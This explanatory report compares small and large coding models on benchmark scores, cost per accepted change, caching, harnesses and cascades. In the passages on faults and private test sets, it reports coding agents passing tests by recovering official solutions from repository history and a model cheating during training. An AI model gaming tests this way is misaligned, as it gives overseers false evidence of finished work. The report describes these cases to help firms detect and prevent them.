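SWE-bench Verified is a fair public test of small edits, because an experienced developer could make most of its fixes within an hour. Models under 10 billion parameters need specialised training to solve many of its problems. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger coding model solved 26.8%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. A 1.7-billion-parameter version solved 18.6%.

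The 4-billion-parameter model solved 60.2% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. If all the problems were equally hard, then by the formula above, a 26.8% chance per attempt would be enough to solve practically all of them. The remaining 40% were therefore largely beyond the model's ability, and more attempts would have helped little. A firm that relies on repeated attempts also needs good tests to identify which ones worked.

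Even tiny models can occasionally fix a bug. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) describes models trained only on records of coding agents at work. One with 22.8 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, solved 3 of 91 SWE-bench Verified problems, and one with 905 million solved 34. These results are impressive for models this small, but a developer using either one would still have to deal with failure most of the time.

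Models of about 30 billion parameters do far better. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.2%, compared with 76.2% for an earlier Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists the smaller model as a 55.6 GB download and the larger as 807 GB. Willison also ran a compressed version of the smaller model that takes up only 16.8 GB. Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from late 2025, scored 80.9%.

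This near-parity probably overstates the small model's ability, since models may have memorised the test's public solutions. The same Qwen model solved only 13.3% of tasks on the newer DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark.

A specialised model doesn't always beat a general one of similar size. Cohere's North Mini Code, a specialised model with about 30 billion parameters, solved 67.6% of SWE-bench Verified, while the general Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 73.4%. The general model also scored higher on the three other agent tests in the comparison Raschka discusses.

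### Long changes across many files

Qwen 3.8 27B, released on 14 August 2026, is among the strongest small models for long work. Four benchmarks show how it compares with frontier models from the middle of the year. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems whose solutions usually span several files. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to finish. DeepSWE 1.1, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE agent mentioned earlier, tests agents on software engineering tasks, and NL2Repo-Bench asks them to build a whole codebase from a written description. The scores, in percent, come from Qwen's descriptions of its small model and Qwen's results for larger ones:

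| Benchmark | Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 | 42.3 | 69.4 | No result | No result |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of short competition problems, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 90.3%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. But it trailed Fable 5 by 18 points on SWE-bench Pro and 28 points on DeepSWE, and it trailed Opus 4.8 by 27 points on NL2Repo-Bench. The small model thus tends to fall further behind as tasks require more work.

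The comparison isn't entirely even. Qwen has an interest in the result and ran many of the tests itself. It tested every model in the table on SWE-bench Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code harness, which may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so poorly there. The Terminal-Bench scores come from different harnesses. On DeepSWE, each larger model's score is the higher of its results in two harnesses, while the small model used only one. All three frontier models have successors, so the gap between Qwen 3.8 27B and the best models of December is probably wider than the table shows.

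Small models are improving quickly. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model more than tripled its DeepSWE score in under four months, so a firm that rejected a small model in the spring has good reason to try again. In November, Microsoft began promoting Qwen 3.8 27B for agent work on developers' own machines (Meswani, 2026, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*).

The model generates a lot of text to reach these scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, it ranked first for general intelligence among 135 open models of similar size, but generated 160 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 43 million. Users can lower its reasoning effort, but Qwen warns that this may increase total token use by causing more failures and retries.

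Larger open models also do better on long tasks. Morph's *Best Open-Source Coding Models in 2026* (2026) lists scores of 90.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 66.9% for GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE. Morph sells access to such models, so this is not neutral evidence. A large specialised model can still score below a small general one. According to The Decoder, Poolside's 118-billion-parameter Laguna S 2.1 scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just below Qwen 3.8 27B.

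### How many of an agent's calls could move

A small model that can't do a whole task may still manage some of the steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates how many model calls small specialised models could reliably handle in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% |
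| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs through their screens | 70% |

Belcak and colleagues reached these figures by judgement. For each agent, they listed what it uses a model for, considered which uses were routine, and gave a percentage. They didn't count the calls in real logs or run a small model in place of the large one. In MetaGPT, they thought small models could handle boilerplate code and templated answers, and left architecture and debugging to large ones.

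Only MetaGPT is mainly a software development agent, so its 60% is the only estimate for coding. That figure is a share of calls and doesn't measure their cost or difficulty. The other 40% may use most of the tokens and include the decisions on which the rest of the task depends. The small models' errors would also add up over a task. If a small model handled 12 of a task's 20 calls with a 99% success rate, at least one of those 12 would go wrong in 11% of tasks.

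The data company Databricks has better evidence about how hard real coding work is. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of the tasks engineers gave to coding agents were of low complexity and about 60% of medium complexity. With the same mix, the firm of 200 developers would have about 10,000 easy tasks, 24,000 medium ones and 6,000 hard ones each month. Its savings would depend mainly on how well a small model did the medium tasks.

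Databricks found that its middle and lower tiers of models handled common tasks well, and decided to send more work to models like Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. But these are cheap closed models of unknown size, so their success doesn't show that a model running on a laptop would do as well.

### Faults that a pass rate misses

Code can pass all its tests and still be unsafe. A function that pastes a user's name straight into a database command works with ordinary names, but an attacker could enter a command instead of a name. Zhang and Kothari cite research that found recurring security flaws in generated code, particularly where programs fail to check their input. The benchmark scores above don't show whether small models make such mistakes more often than large ones, so a firm should apply the same security checks to both.

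Correct code can also be slow. LeetCode rejects solutions that take too long, and Zhang and Kothari count these rejections separately from wrong answers. Most functional tests have no strict time limit, so a slow solution passes and the firm later spends more on computing to run it.

*Energy-Aware Code Generation with LLMs* (Ashraf, Danish and colleagues, 2025) compared three 3-billion-parameter models with GPT-4 and a DeepSeek reasoning model on 150 problems, measuring the energy used to run the code rather than to generate it. The large models were more often correct at every difficulty level. The small models' code used the same amount of energy or less on just over 52% of the problems, which is hardly an advantage because that figure includes ties. The researchers also helped the small models by using ChatGPT to clean up answers that contained more than one solution.

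An agent can even pass tests without doing the work, for instance by copying the official solution. At Databricks, a few models' early scores were suspiciously high, and Gaba and colleagues found that agents could recover the original solution from the repository's history. Large models can cheat too, as Cursor's trillion-parameter Composer 2.5 sometimes did during training. Reinforcement learning probably contributes, because it can reward a model for passing tests by any means. A firm should therefore inspect some of the work that passes, whatever the model's size.

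### How to build a private test set

A firm can test models on changes that its own developers have already made. The procedure below largely follows the one at Databricks:

1. Choose recent changes that people wrote and the firm has merged into its code. Leave out changes by bots or AI, and any without good tests.
2. Describe the result that the developer wanted, without hinting at the solution. Gaba and colleagues removed explanations of why a fix was right, because they made the task too easy.
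3. Hide the tests from the agent, and check by hand that they accept any correct solution. One test at Databricks demanded exact wording and failed good work, so the engineers rewrote it.
4. Cut the agent's copy of the code off from the repository's history, so that the agent can't look up the original solution. Block downloads of the solution as well. Qwen does this in NL2Repo-Bench by disabling commands that fetch the codebase the agent is meant to build.
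5. Run each model with the harness, compression and context length that developers will actually use. When the agent reports that it has finished, add the hidden tests and run them. Databricks doesn't use a language model as the judge, because it found that this rewards code that merely sounds right.
6. Run every task several times with each model, and sort the results by difficulty.

Databricks limited its tasks to changes within a few modules, which makes the tasks easier to specify and grade. A firm that wants to use agents for long changes should also test them on changes that span many modules, or small models will look more capable than they are.

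It also needs enough hard tasks. The 200 private tests in the earlier budget would include only about 30 hard ones at Databricks' mix. The uncertainty in a pass rate p measured on n tasks is roughly:

95% margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way with 30 tasks and 11 with 80. Repeated runs reduce the luck in individual attempts but not the luck in which tasks the firm chose. It therefore helps to include a larger share of hard tasks than real work contains, then weight each group by how often it occurs in real work.

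Suppose a small model passes 90% of the easy tasks, 70% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones. It could be useful for the 10,000 easy tasks each month, but the firm might reject it altogether after seeing only its weighted average of 67.5%.

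## From the price of a token to the cost of finished work

If a model passes 67.5% of its tasks, the firm still pays for the tokens used on the other 32.5%, and a developer has usually spent time finding out that the code was wrong. The cost of the changes the firm accepts should include both, which can make a model with cheaper tokens more expensive to use.

### Cost per accepted change

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If each attempt is independent of the last and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average. Their measure leaves out the cost of checking the answers, which for code can be larger than the cost of the tokens. Arize's *How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing*, a blog post from a company that sells AI monitoring tools, counts reviews and human validation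 too. Putting the two together gives:

cost per accepted change = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a small model costs $0.10 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a large one costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. A developer checks each attempt, and an hour of the developer's time costs $90:

| Checking time per attempt | Checking cost | Small model, per accepted change | Large model, per accepted change |
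|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| 30 seconds | $0.75 | $1.70 | $2.19 |
| 56 seconds | $1.40 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 minutes | $7.50 | $15.20 | $10.63 |
| 15 minutes | $22.50 | $45.20 | $29.38 |

With free checking, the small model is six times cheaper. With five minutes of review, it is 43% more expensive. The order changes at:

break-even checking cost = (small model's success rate × large model's cost − large model's success rate × small model's cost) ÷ (difference in success rates)

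Here the break-even checking cost is (0.5 × $1.00 − 0.8 × $0.10) ÷ 0.3 = $1.40, or 56 seconds of the developer's time. Making the small model cheaper hardly helps, since even free tokens would raise the break-even only to 67 seconds. As checking gets more expensive, the ratio between the two models' costs approaches the ratio of their success rates, so the small model never costs more than 1.6 times as much as the large one.

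The example firm's developers start 40,000 tasks a month. Five minutes of checking for each would cost $300,000, compared with $22,000 for the tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose Opus succeeds 80% of the time. A model at Haiku 5.5's price, about two cents a task, would then need these success rates to match it:

| Checking time per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 27% |
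| 1 minute | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 75% |
| 15 minutes | 78% |

With five minutes of checking, a saving of 97% on tokens therefore makes up for only about five percentage points of success.

### When retries are not independent

A model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, as mini-coder's repeated attempts showed. Using one average success rate ignores this and underestimates the number of attempts needed. The small model in the earlier example passed 90% of easy tasks, 70% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. Its average of 67.5% implies 1.48 attempts per success, but calculating the attempts for each group and then averaging them gives 1.89, or 27% more. Erol and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the cost of each task before averaging.

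They also include a human expert as an alternative, because otherwise the cost of a task the model can never do is infinite. Suppose a developer would need an hour, at $90, to make a change. Repeatedly trying a model that costs $7.60 per attempt, including review, is then worthwhile only if the model succeeds at least 8.4% of the time. Models easily reach that rate on most tasks, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks fall below it, so a firm needs a rule such as giving up after two failures.

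Failed attempts also tend to use more tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites SWE-Effi, a 2025 study in which agents used about four times as many resources on unresolved attempts as on successful ones. The formula still holds if the firm averages the cost over all attempts, but if the firm measures only successful runs, it will underestimate the bill, especially for the weaker model. If failures cost four times as much as successes, a small model that succeeds half the time and costs $0.10 per success will cost an average of $0.25 per attempt and $0.50 per accepted change, before checking.

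The formula counts every accepted change as correct, but some errors get past the check, and a bug that reaches customers may cost far more than a review. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts a price on each wrong answer and compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On difficult mathematics questions, the reasoning models gave better value once an error cost more than $0.20. Including a price for waiting time, of up to $5 a minute, raised that threshold to $10. These figures apply to mathematics and to older models, but few bugs in a company's product cost less than $10.

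### Measured reversals

At Databricks, the model with the cheaper tokens produced the higher bill even before anyone had reviewed its work. In the company's July 2026 benchmark, Gaba and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, the mid-priced Sonnet 5 and the more expensive Opus 4.8. Sonnet cost about 1.7 times less per token but used 1.9 times as many tokens:

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks passed | Cost per passed task |
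|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | $2.09 | 81% | $2.58 |
| Opus 4.8 | $1.94 | 87% | $2.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.28 | Statistically tied with Opus 4.8 | About $1.47 |

Sonnet processed more input and ran longer, but produced a worse result. The 8% difference in price per task is small and could easily have disappeared with another set of tasks. GLM-5.2 is a counterexample in the same test, since its cheaper tokens did lead to cheaper tasks of about the same quality.

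Microsoft found both outcomes with a single pair of models. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) describes 150 runs of Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Sonnet 5, whose list prices were a third lower for new input, cached input and output. The runs covered 12 software architecture scenarios and three upgrades of projects built with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit. Each model tried each scenario five times, and a language model graded the results:

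| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Architecture, attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture, followed established conventions | 90% | 78% |
| Upgrades, cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |
| Upgrades, attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
| Upgrades, correct configuration | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 was slightly cheaper on architecture but 3.7 times as expensive on upgrades. Microsoft's "task completion" rate is the share of runs that attempted the right task, so it makes the upgrade results look better than they were. Neither model completed the change of build tools that the upgrades needed, because the documentation left out important steps. By the formula above, an accepted upgrade had an infinite cost with both models. A firm in that position would gain more from documenting the missing steps than from changing models.

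The cost difference in the architecture results is also less clear than it looks from the prices alone. If the convention scores are treated as pass rates, both models cost about 80 cents per run that attempted the right task and followed the conventions. The test covered only 15 scenarios and used each model's default settings, so it isn't enough to determine which model is generally cheaper.

### How common reversals are

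A larger comparison suggests that reversals are a minority. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions and compared every pair of models on each set. The model with the lower list price produced the higher bill in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. In a revised version with 12 sets, including agent tasks, the share rises to 32%, so a buyer who always picked the lower list price would get the lower bill about two times in three.

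Most of the reversals came from reasoning tokens, which customers pay for as output even when they can't see them. When Chen and colleagues left these tokens out of the bill, 70% of the reversals disappeared. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% lower than GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more over the nine sets. On one mathematics problem that both models answered correctly, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of answering all the questions, right or wrong, so their results concern the top line of the formula and not the success rate.

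In another test, the cheaper models did produce cheaper attempts, but a little checking would still have reversed the order. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives the cost of answering questions about a codebase and writing tests for it, with 642 trials per model. The figures in the first two columns are approximate readings:

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks passed | Cost per pass, free checking | Cost per pass, five minutes' checking |
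|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.35 | 15% | $2.33 | $52.33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | $1.15 | 35% | $3.29 | $24.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.90 | 40% | $4.75 | $23.50 |

Ten seconds of checking per attempt would be enough to make Gemini 3 Flash more expensive than GPT-5.3 Codex. But more expensive models didn't always pass more tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost more than GPT-5.4 and passed fewer.

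Nearly all these comparisons are between large laboratories' models at different price levels, or between those models and large open ones. They show that token prices are an unreliable guide to the cost of a task, but not that a small specialised model would use twice as many tokens or fail as often.

### A small model against Opus

The Belgian research institute imec made a more direct comparison. For imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, published in July 2026, engineers gave the same 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to models they hosted themselves and to Opus 4.8, all inside Claude Code. The smallest was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model that at 35 billion parameters slightly exceeds even the stretched definition of small. It ran on one of imec's own H200s, and the cost below uses advertised rental prices:

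| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all 64 attempts | $1.62 | $98 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.025 | $1.53 |
| Tasks solved | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Cost per solved task, free checking | $0.07 | $2.45 |
| Cost per solved task, five minutes' checking | $20.28 | $14.45 |

If checking is free, the small model is about 36 times cheaper. The large model becomes cheaper once checking costs more than $2.17 per attempt, or 87 seconds at $90 an hour. The $1.62 assumes that the chip is busy for the whole 28 minutes of the test. If the firm used the chip only during working hours and paid for the idle time too, the break-even would fall to $1.95. The small model's weakness here is its success rate, so cheaper hardware wouldn't help it much.

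A better small model changes the result considerably. In September, imec reused the 64 tasks to test Qwen 3.8 27B for *Does your harness matter more than your model?* In Claude Code, the model solved 33 tasks (52%) for $10.26 at rental prices, or 16 cents an attempt. Against the July figures for Opus 4.8, the break-even checking cost rises to $6.30, or just over four minutes, which is longer than many small changes take to review.

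This figure is rough for several reasons. With 64 tasks, a success rate of about 50% has a margin of error of around 12 points, which is more than the gap between the two models. Opus also has newer and cheaper successors. SWE-bench Pro's usual set-up can leak the official fix through the repository's history, as the first set-up at Databricks did. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) removed the history and restricted internet access in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at its highest setting fell from 77% to 59%. If Opus also benefited from such leaks in July, its true advantage was smaller. imec repeated its September experiment after finding that the agents had misbehaved, so the July and September success rates may not be strictly comparable.

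### Why the same task can cost thirty times as much

A firm can't reliably estimate its cost per attempt from a handful of trials. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times. A model's most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. At Microsoft, two Sonnet 5 runs on the same prompt used 16,000 and 6.6 million tokens.

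These differences average out over many tasks. If the standard deviation of the cost per task equals the average cost, the average measured in a 20-task pilot would have a standard error of 22%, enough to hide the difference between Sonnet and Opus at Databricks. Over the example firm's 40,000 tasks, the standard error would be 0.5%. The monthly bill is therefore much easier to predict than the cost of any one task.

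Spending more on a run often does little to improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest, then stopped improving. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. A spending limit per attempt would be especially useful with a model like Kimi K2, which had the highest token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight models.

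Such limits are hard to set task by task. Human experts' ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to token use, and about 7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The models did little better at predicting their own token use. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all eight models tended to guess too low.

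### Reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, and changing it can affect the price of a task as much as switching models. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different settings in October 2026. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost per task was $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra high. The average number of model calls rose from about 15 to 28, and each call processed the growing context again. Across all models and tests, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks solved at both.

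A firm considering a small model should therefore also test a large one at low effort, which may give most of the saving without a new model or a server. But turning reasoning off completely can raise the cost. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

Higher effort settings usually solve more tasks overall but may fail some that lower settings solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five more tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, so chance explains some of these losses. When they started at the lowest setting and moved to the highest only after an attempt failed a reliable check, the median token bill on the corrected SWE-bench Pro was 15.5% lower than when they always used the highest setting, with no loss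 of success. The same approach can be applied across models, as a cascade.

### Cached input

Agents reread their context at every call, so the price of cached input strongly affects the cost of long tasks. In Bai and colleagues' detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest part of the bill in every phase, although each output token cost far more than a cached input token.

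A small model can lose its cost advantage when the service running it doesn't offer caching. Running imec's 64 tasks on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B cost $57.67 through Alibaba's paid service, which offered no caching for that model, compared with $1.62 on a rented chip. Through Alibaba, each solved task cost $2.43, practically the same as with Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model, cost only $2.13 for all 64 tasks through DeepSeek's own service, because up to 98% of a coding agent's input is cached and DeepSeek charges very little for cached input.

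Lower cached rates have also made frontier models more competitive on long tasks. LeadDev's *Cut AI-coding costs without slowing down* (2026), a promoted article by Larridin, a company that helps firms manage AI spending, reports that the price of one task fell by 42% when Anthropic lowered the cached rate for Fable 5.1 from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. That is plausible, since the same change would have cut the price of the example firm's standard task by 38%, from $1.85 to $1.14. Anthropic has since lowered the rate to $0.20 with Fable 5.2.

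At that rate, the standard task costs 2.6 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on GLM-5.2. If each of the task's 20 calls has 150,000 tokens of context instead of 50,000, with the same amounts of new input and output, it costs $1.31 on Fable and $0.87 on GLM, or 1.5 times as much. Fable's output tokens still cost nine times as much as GLM's, but they make up a smaller part of the bill. If Fable also needed a third fewer calls, the two models would cost about the same.

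Customers get the low rate only while the cached text is available. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, and each use restarts that period. A coffee break or a slow test run can take longer. Changing the model or the effort setting also discards the cache, and so does connecting a new tool, because the list of tools comes at the start of the prompt.

On Opus 5.5, rereading 50,000 cached tokens costs one cent, while processing and storing them again after the cache expires costs 25 cents. Anthropic charges twice the normal input price to keep text for an hour, compared with 1.25 times for shorter storage, which adds 12 cents for the standard task's 40,000 new tokens. Since each avoided expiry saves 24 cents, the longer storage pays for itself if it prevents at least one expiry in every two tasks.

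### The harness

The choice of harness can double the cost without changing the success rate. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses at the same effort level, and some tasks cost more than twice as much in Claude Code or Codex as in Pi, a simpler harness. Pi sent about a third as much context on each turn and finished in fewer runs.

imec also found a twofold difference, but Pi was not the winner. With GLM-5.3 Flash on four H200s at rental prices, 64 tasks cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in both Claude Code and Pi, while the number solved was 32 or 33 in every case. That works out at $0.69 per solved task in Codex and $1.41 in the other two. With Qwen 3.8 27B, all three harnesses cost between $9 and $10.26. The best harness thus seems to depend on the model, and a firm should test the two together. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison with a similar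 result, in which the cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses although the model and the review process stayed the same.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always reduce the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output. The cost rose by 6.8% because the agent needed extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

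A fault in the harness can cost more than any of this. During imec's tests, a new version of Claude Code broke the cache, and the share of input read from the cache fell from 97% to 30%. At Opus 5.5 prices, a 30% hit rate would raise the cost of the example firm's standard task from $0.55 to about $3.03. Pi had a different fault that left one or two agents repeating the same text until imec's software stopped them after four hours. imec left those runs out of Pi's published results, but a firm would have had to pay for them. Firms should therefore monitor cache use and run times after every harness update, whether the model is small or large.

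### The price of waiting

Slow answers cost money if a developer has to wait for them. Sun and colleagues add this to the token bill:

total cost = token bill + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

With waiting time valued at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting compared.

The example firm's standard task has 10,000 output tokens. At 40 tokens a second, about the speed of a 30-billion-parameter sparse model on a Mac, generating them takes 250 seconds, and the wait costs $2.33 at that wage. At 100 tokens a second, the wait costs $0.93. The $1.40 difference is more than twice the price of the whole task on Opus 5.5. A slow local model can therefore be more expensive than a fast paid one, even if its tokens are free and it succeeds just as often.

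This assumes that the developer does nothing useful in the meantime, which is too pessimistic for agents working in the background. If the developer loses only a tenth of the waiting time, the difference falls to 14 cents. The formula also leaves out the cost of interruptions. For most agent tasks, waiting probably costs much less than the full wage, whereas a programmer waiting for the next line of code is idle.

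### When cheap tokens do mean cheap work

The small model stays cheaper when it succeeds nearly as often as the large one. At the original prices of $0.10 and $1.00 an attempt, if the small model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and the large one on 97%, the large model becomes cheaper only when checking each attempt costs more than $11.47, or more than seven and a half minutes of review. Few easy changes need that long. On hard tasks, with success rates of 20% and 60%, the large model becomes cheaper once checking costs more than 35 cents, or 14 seconds of review.

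Automatic checks help even more. If tests catch every failed attempt before a developer sees it, the firm pays for one human review per accepted change, whichever model wrote the code. With a five-minute review, the small model from the first example then costs $7.70 and the large one $8.75, so the small one is again cheaper. In this example, the tests have to catch about 81% of the failures for the small model to break even with the large one. A firm with good tests can use weaker models profitably, and writing more tests may save it more money than finding cheaper tokens.

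Latitude's *benchmarking frontier models as coding agents* offers some support for this. When the agents had tests to run, every model fixed every bug and the costs differed by a factor of 14, so the cheapest model was clearly the right choice. But Claude-based agents wrote the tasks, and they were easy enough for all the models, so the result is weak evidence about harder work.

Cheap tokens are also more likely to save money when replies are short, because a model has little room to waste them. Running LiveCodeBench, which needs only one reply per problem, cost Chen and colleagues $7.11 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $77.20 with Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, that model cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 does now. But the reasoning has to be short too. Gemini 3 Flash cost $162.60 on the same problems,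 although its list price was about a ninth of Opus 4.6's.

Line completion is the best case for a small model. A request with 2,000 new input tokens and 20 output tokens costs about 0.8 cents on Opus 5.5, while each second that a $90-an-hour developer waits costs 2.5 cents. A small model that replies one second sooner saves developer time worth about three times the price of the large model's tokens. The developer can also reject a bad suggestion at a glance.

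## Using small and large models together

A firm with both easy and hard work can try a small model first and use a large one if the small one fails, choose a model for each task in advance according to difficulty, or divide a single task between the two. Most of these arrangements save money only if the firm can find out cheaply which work the small model can do.

### When trying the small model first pays

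In a cascade, the small model attempts the task and a check accepts or rejects the result. If the check rejects it, the large model does the task from the beginning. Suppose a small-model attempt costs s, the check costs v, a large-model attempt costs L, and the small model succeeds with probability p. If the check is always right, the average cost is:

cost of the cascade = s + v + (1 − p) × L

Starting with the large model costs L, so the cascade is cheaper when:

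p > (s + v) ÷ L

If an attempt costs $0.10 with the small model and $1.00 with the large one, and checking is free, trying the small model first saves money only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. A check that costs $0.30 raises the threshold to 40%. On hard tasks, where the small model might succeed only 20% of the time, trying it first with that check costs an average of $1.20 per task, so the firm would do better to start with the large model.

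The formula assumes that only the small model's work needs the check. If a developer has to review the large model's work too, the threshold becomes (s + v) ÷ (L + v), which is 89% for a five-minute review costing $7.50. A cascade therefore works best with an automatic check, such as a good set of tests.

The threshold can be very low when the price gap is wide. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is cheap but not small, solved 62.4% of the problems at 4.5 cents per problem, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at 78 cents. If checking is free, the threshold is only 6%. At DeepSeek's actual success rate, trying it first would still save money if an automatic check cost up to 44 cents per problem.

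### A cascade on real bug fixes

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, paired the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash with the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7. They recorded both models' attempts at 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, then calculated what a cascade would have cost if the small model had up to two hours per problem:

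| | Large model only | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, all problems | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| GPU-hours, easy problems | 821 | 546 |
| Problems solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| Average time per problem | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

The small model solved about 43% of the full benchmark, but the cascade saved only 16.4% overall, and 33.5% on easy problems. The small model's failed attempts also use compute, and the problems it solves tend to be ones that the large model would have solved with less compute than average. On the large model, an easy problem took 4.3 GPU-hours, compared with 5.5 for the average problem. On hard problems, the small model succeeded only 2% of the time, so nearly every first attempt was wasted.

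These results depend on the benchmark's own tests, which the cascade used to decide which attempts had failed. A firm rarely has such tests for work that nobody has done yet. The small rise in problems solved may come from making a second attempt rather than from any special strength of the small model. Because the cascade doubles the waiting time, it is best suited to work that runs in the background.

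### Failures that the check misses

A check that accepts bad work makes a cascade look cheaper than it is. Let A be the share of tasks whose results the check accepts, m the share where it accepts a mistake that the large model would have avoided, and E the cost of each such mistake. The cascade then pays when:

A > (s + v + m × E) ÷ L

Suppose the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the check misses a quarter of the small model's failures. The check then accepts the small model's results on 70% of tasks, including 10% where the result is wrong. At the prices above, with a $0.30 check, the model bill is $0.70 per task. With a perfect check it would be $0.80, because more tasks would go to the large model. But if each missed mistake costs more than $3, or two minutes of a developer's time, starting with the large model is cheaper.

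A language model checking another model's output could realistically miss a quarter of failures. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), GPT-4o mini checked school mathematics answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, probably because better models make subtler mistakes.

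On harder mathematics, a stronger checker missed only about 5% of the errors but rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. A firm using it would often pay for the large model unnecessarily. Rajput and colleagues also tried training the small model on the corrected answers, as a firm might do with its own logs, but this made it worse. Throughout that experiment, the error rate estimated from the checker's results was about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A firm should therefore have people inspect some of the accepted work.

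*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* found that, leaving aside waiting time, a single large model generally beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The best cascade in the study started with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that was good at detecting its own mistakes, though not especially accurate. These results are again for mathematics and may not carry over to code, where tests can catch many errors that a language model would miss.

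### Routing by predicted difficulty

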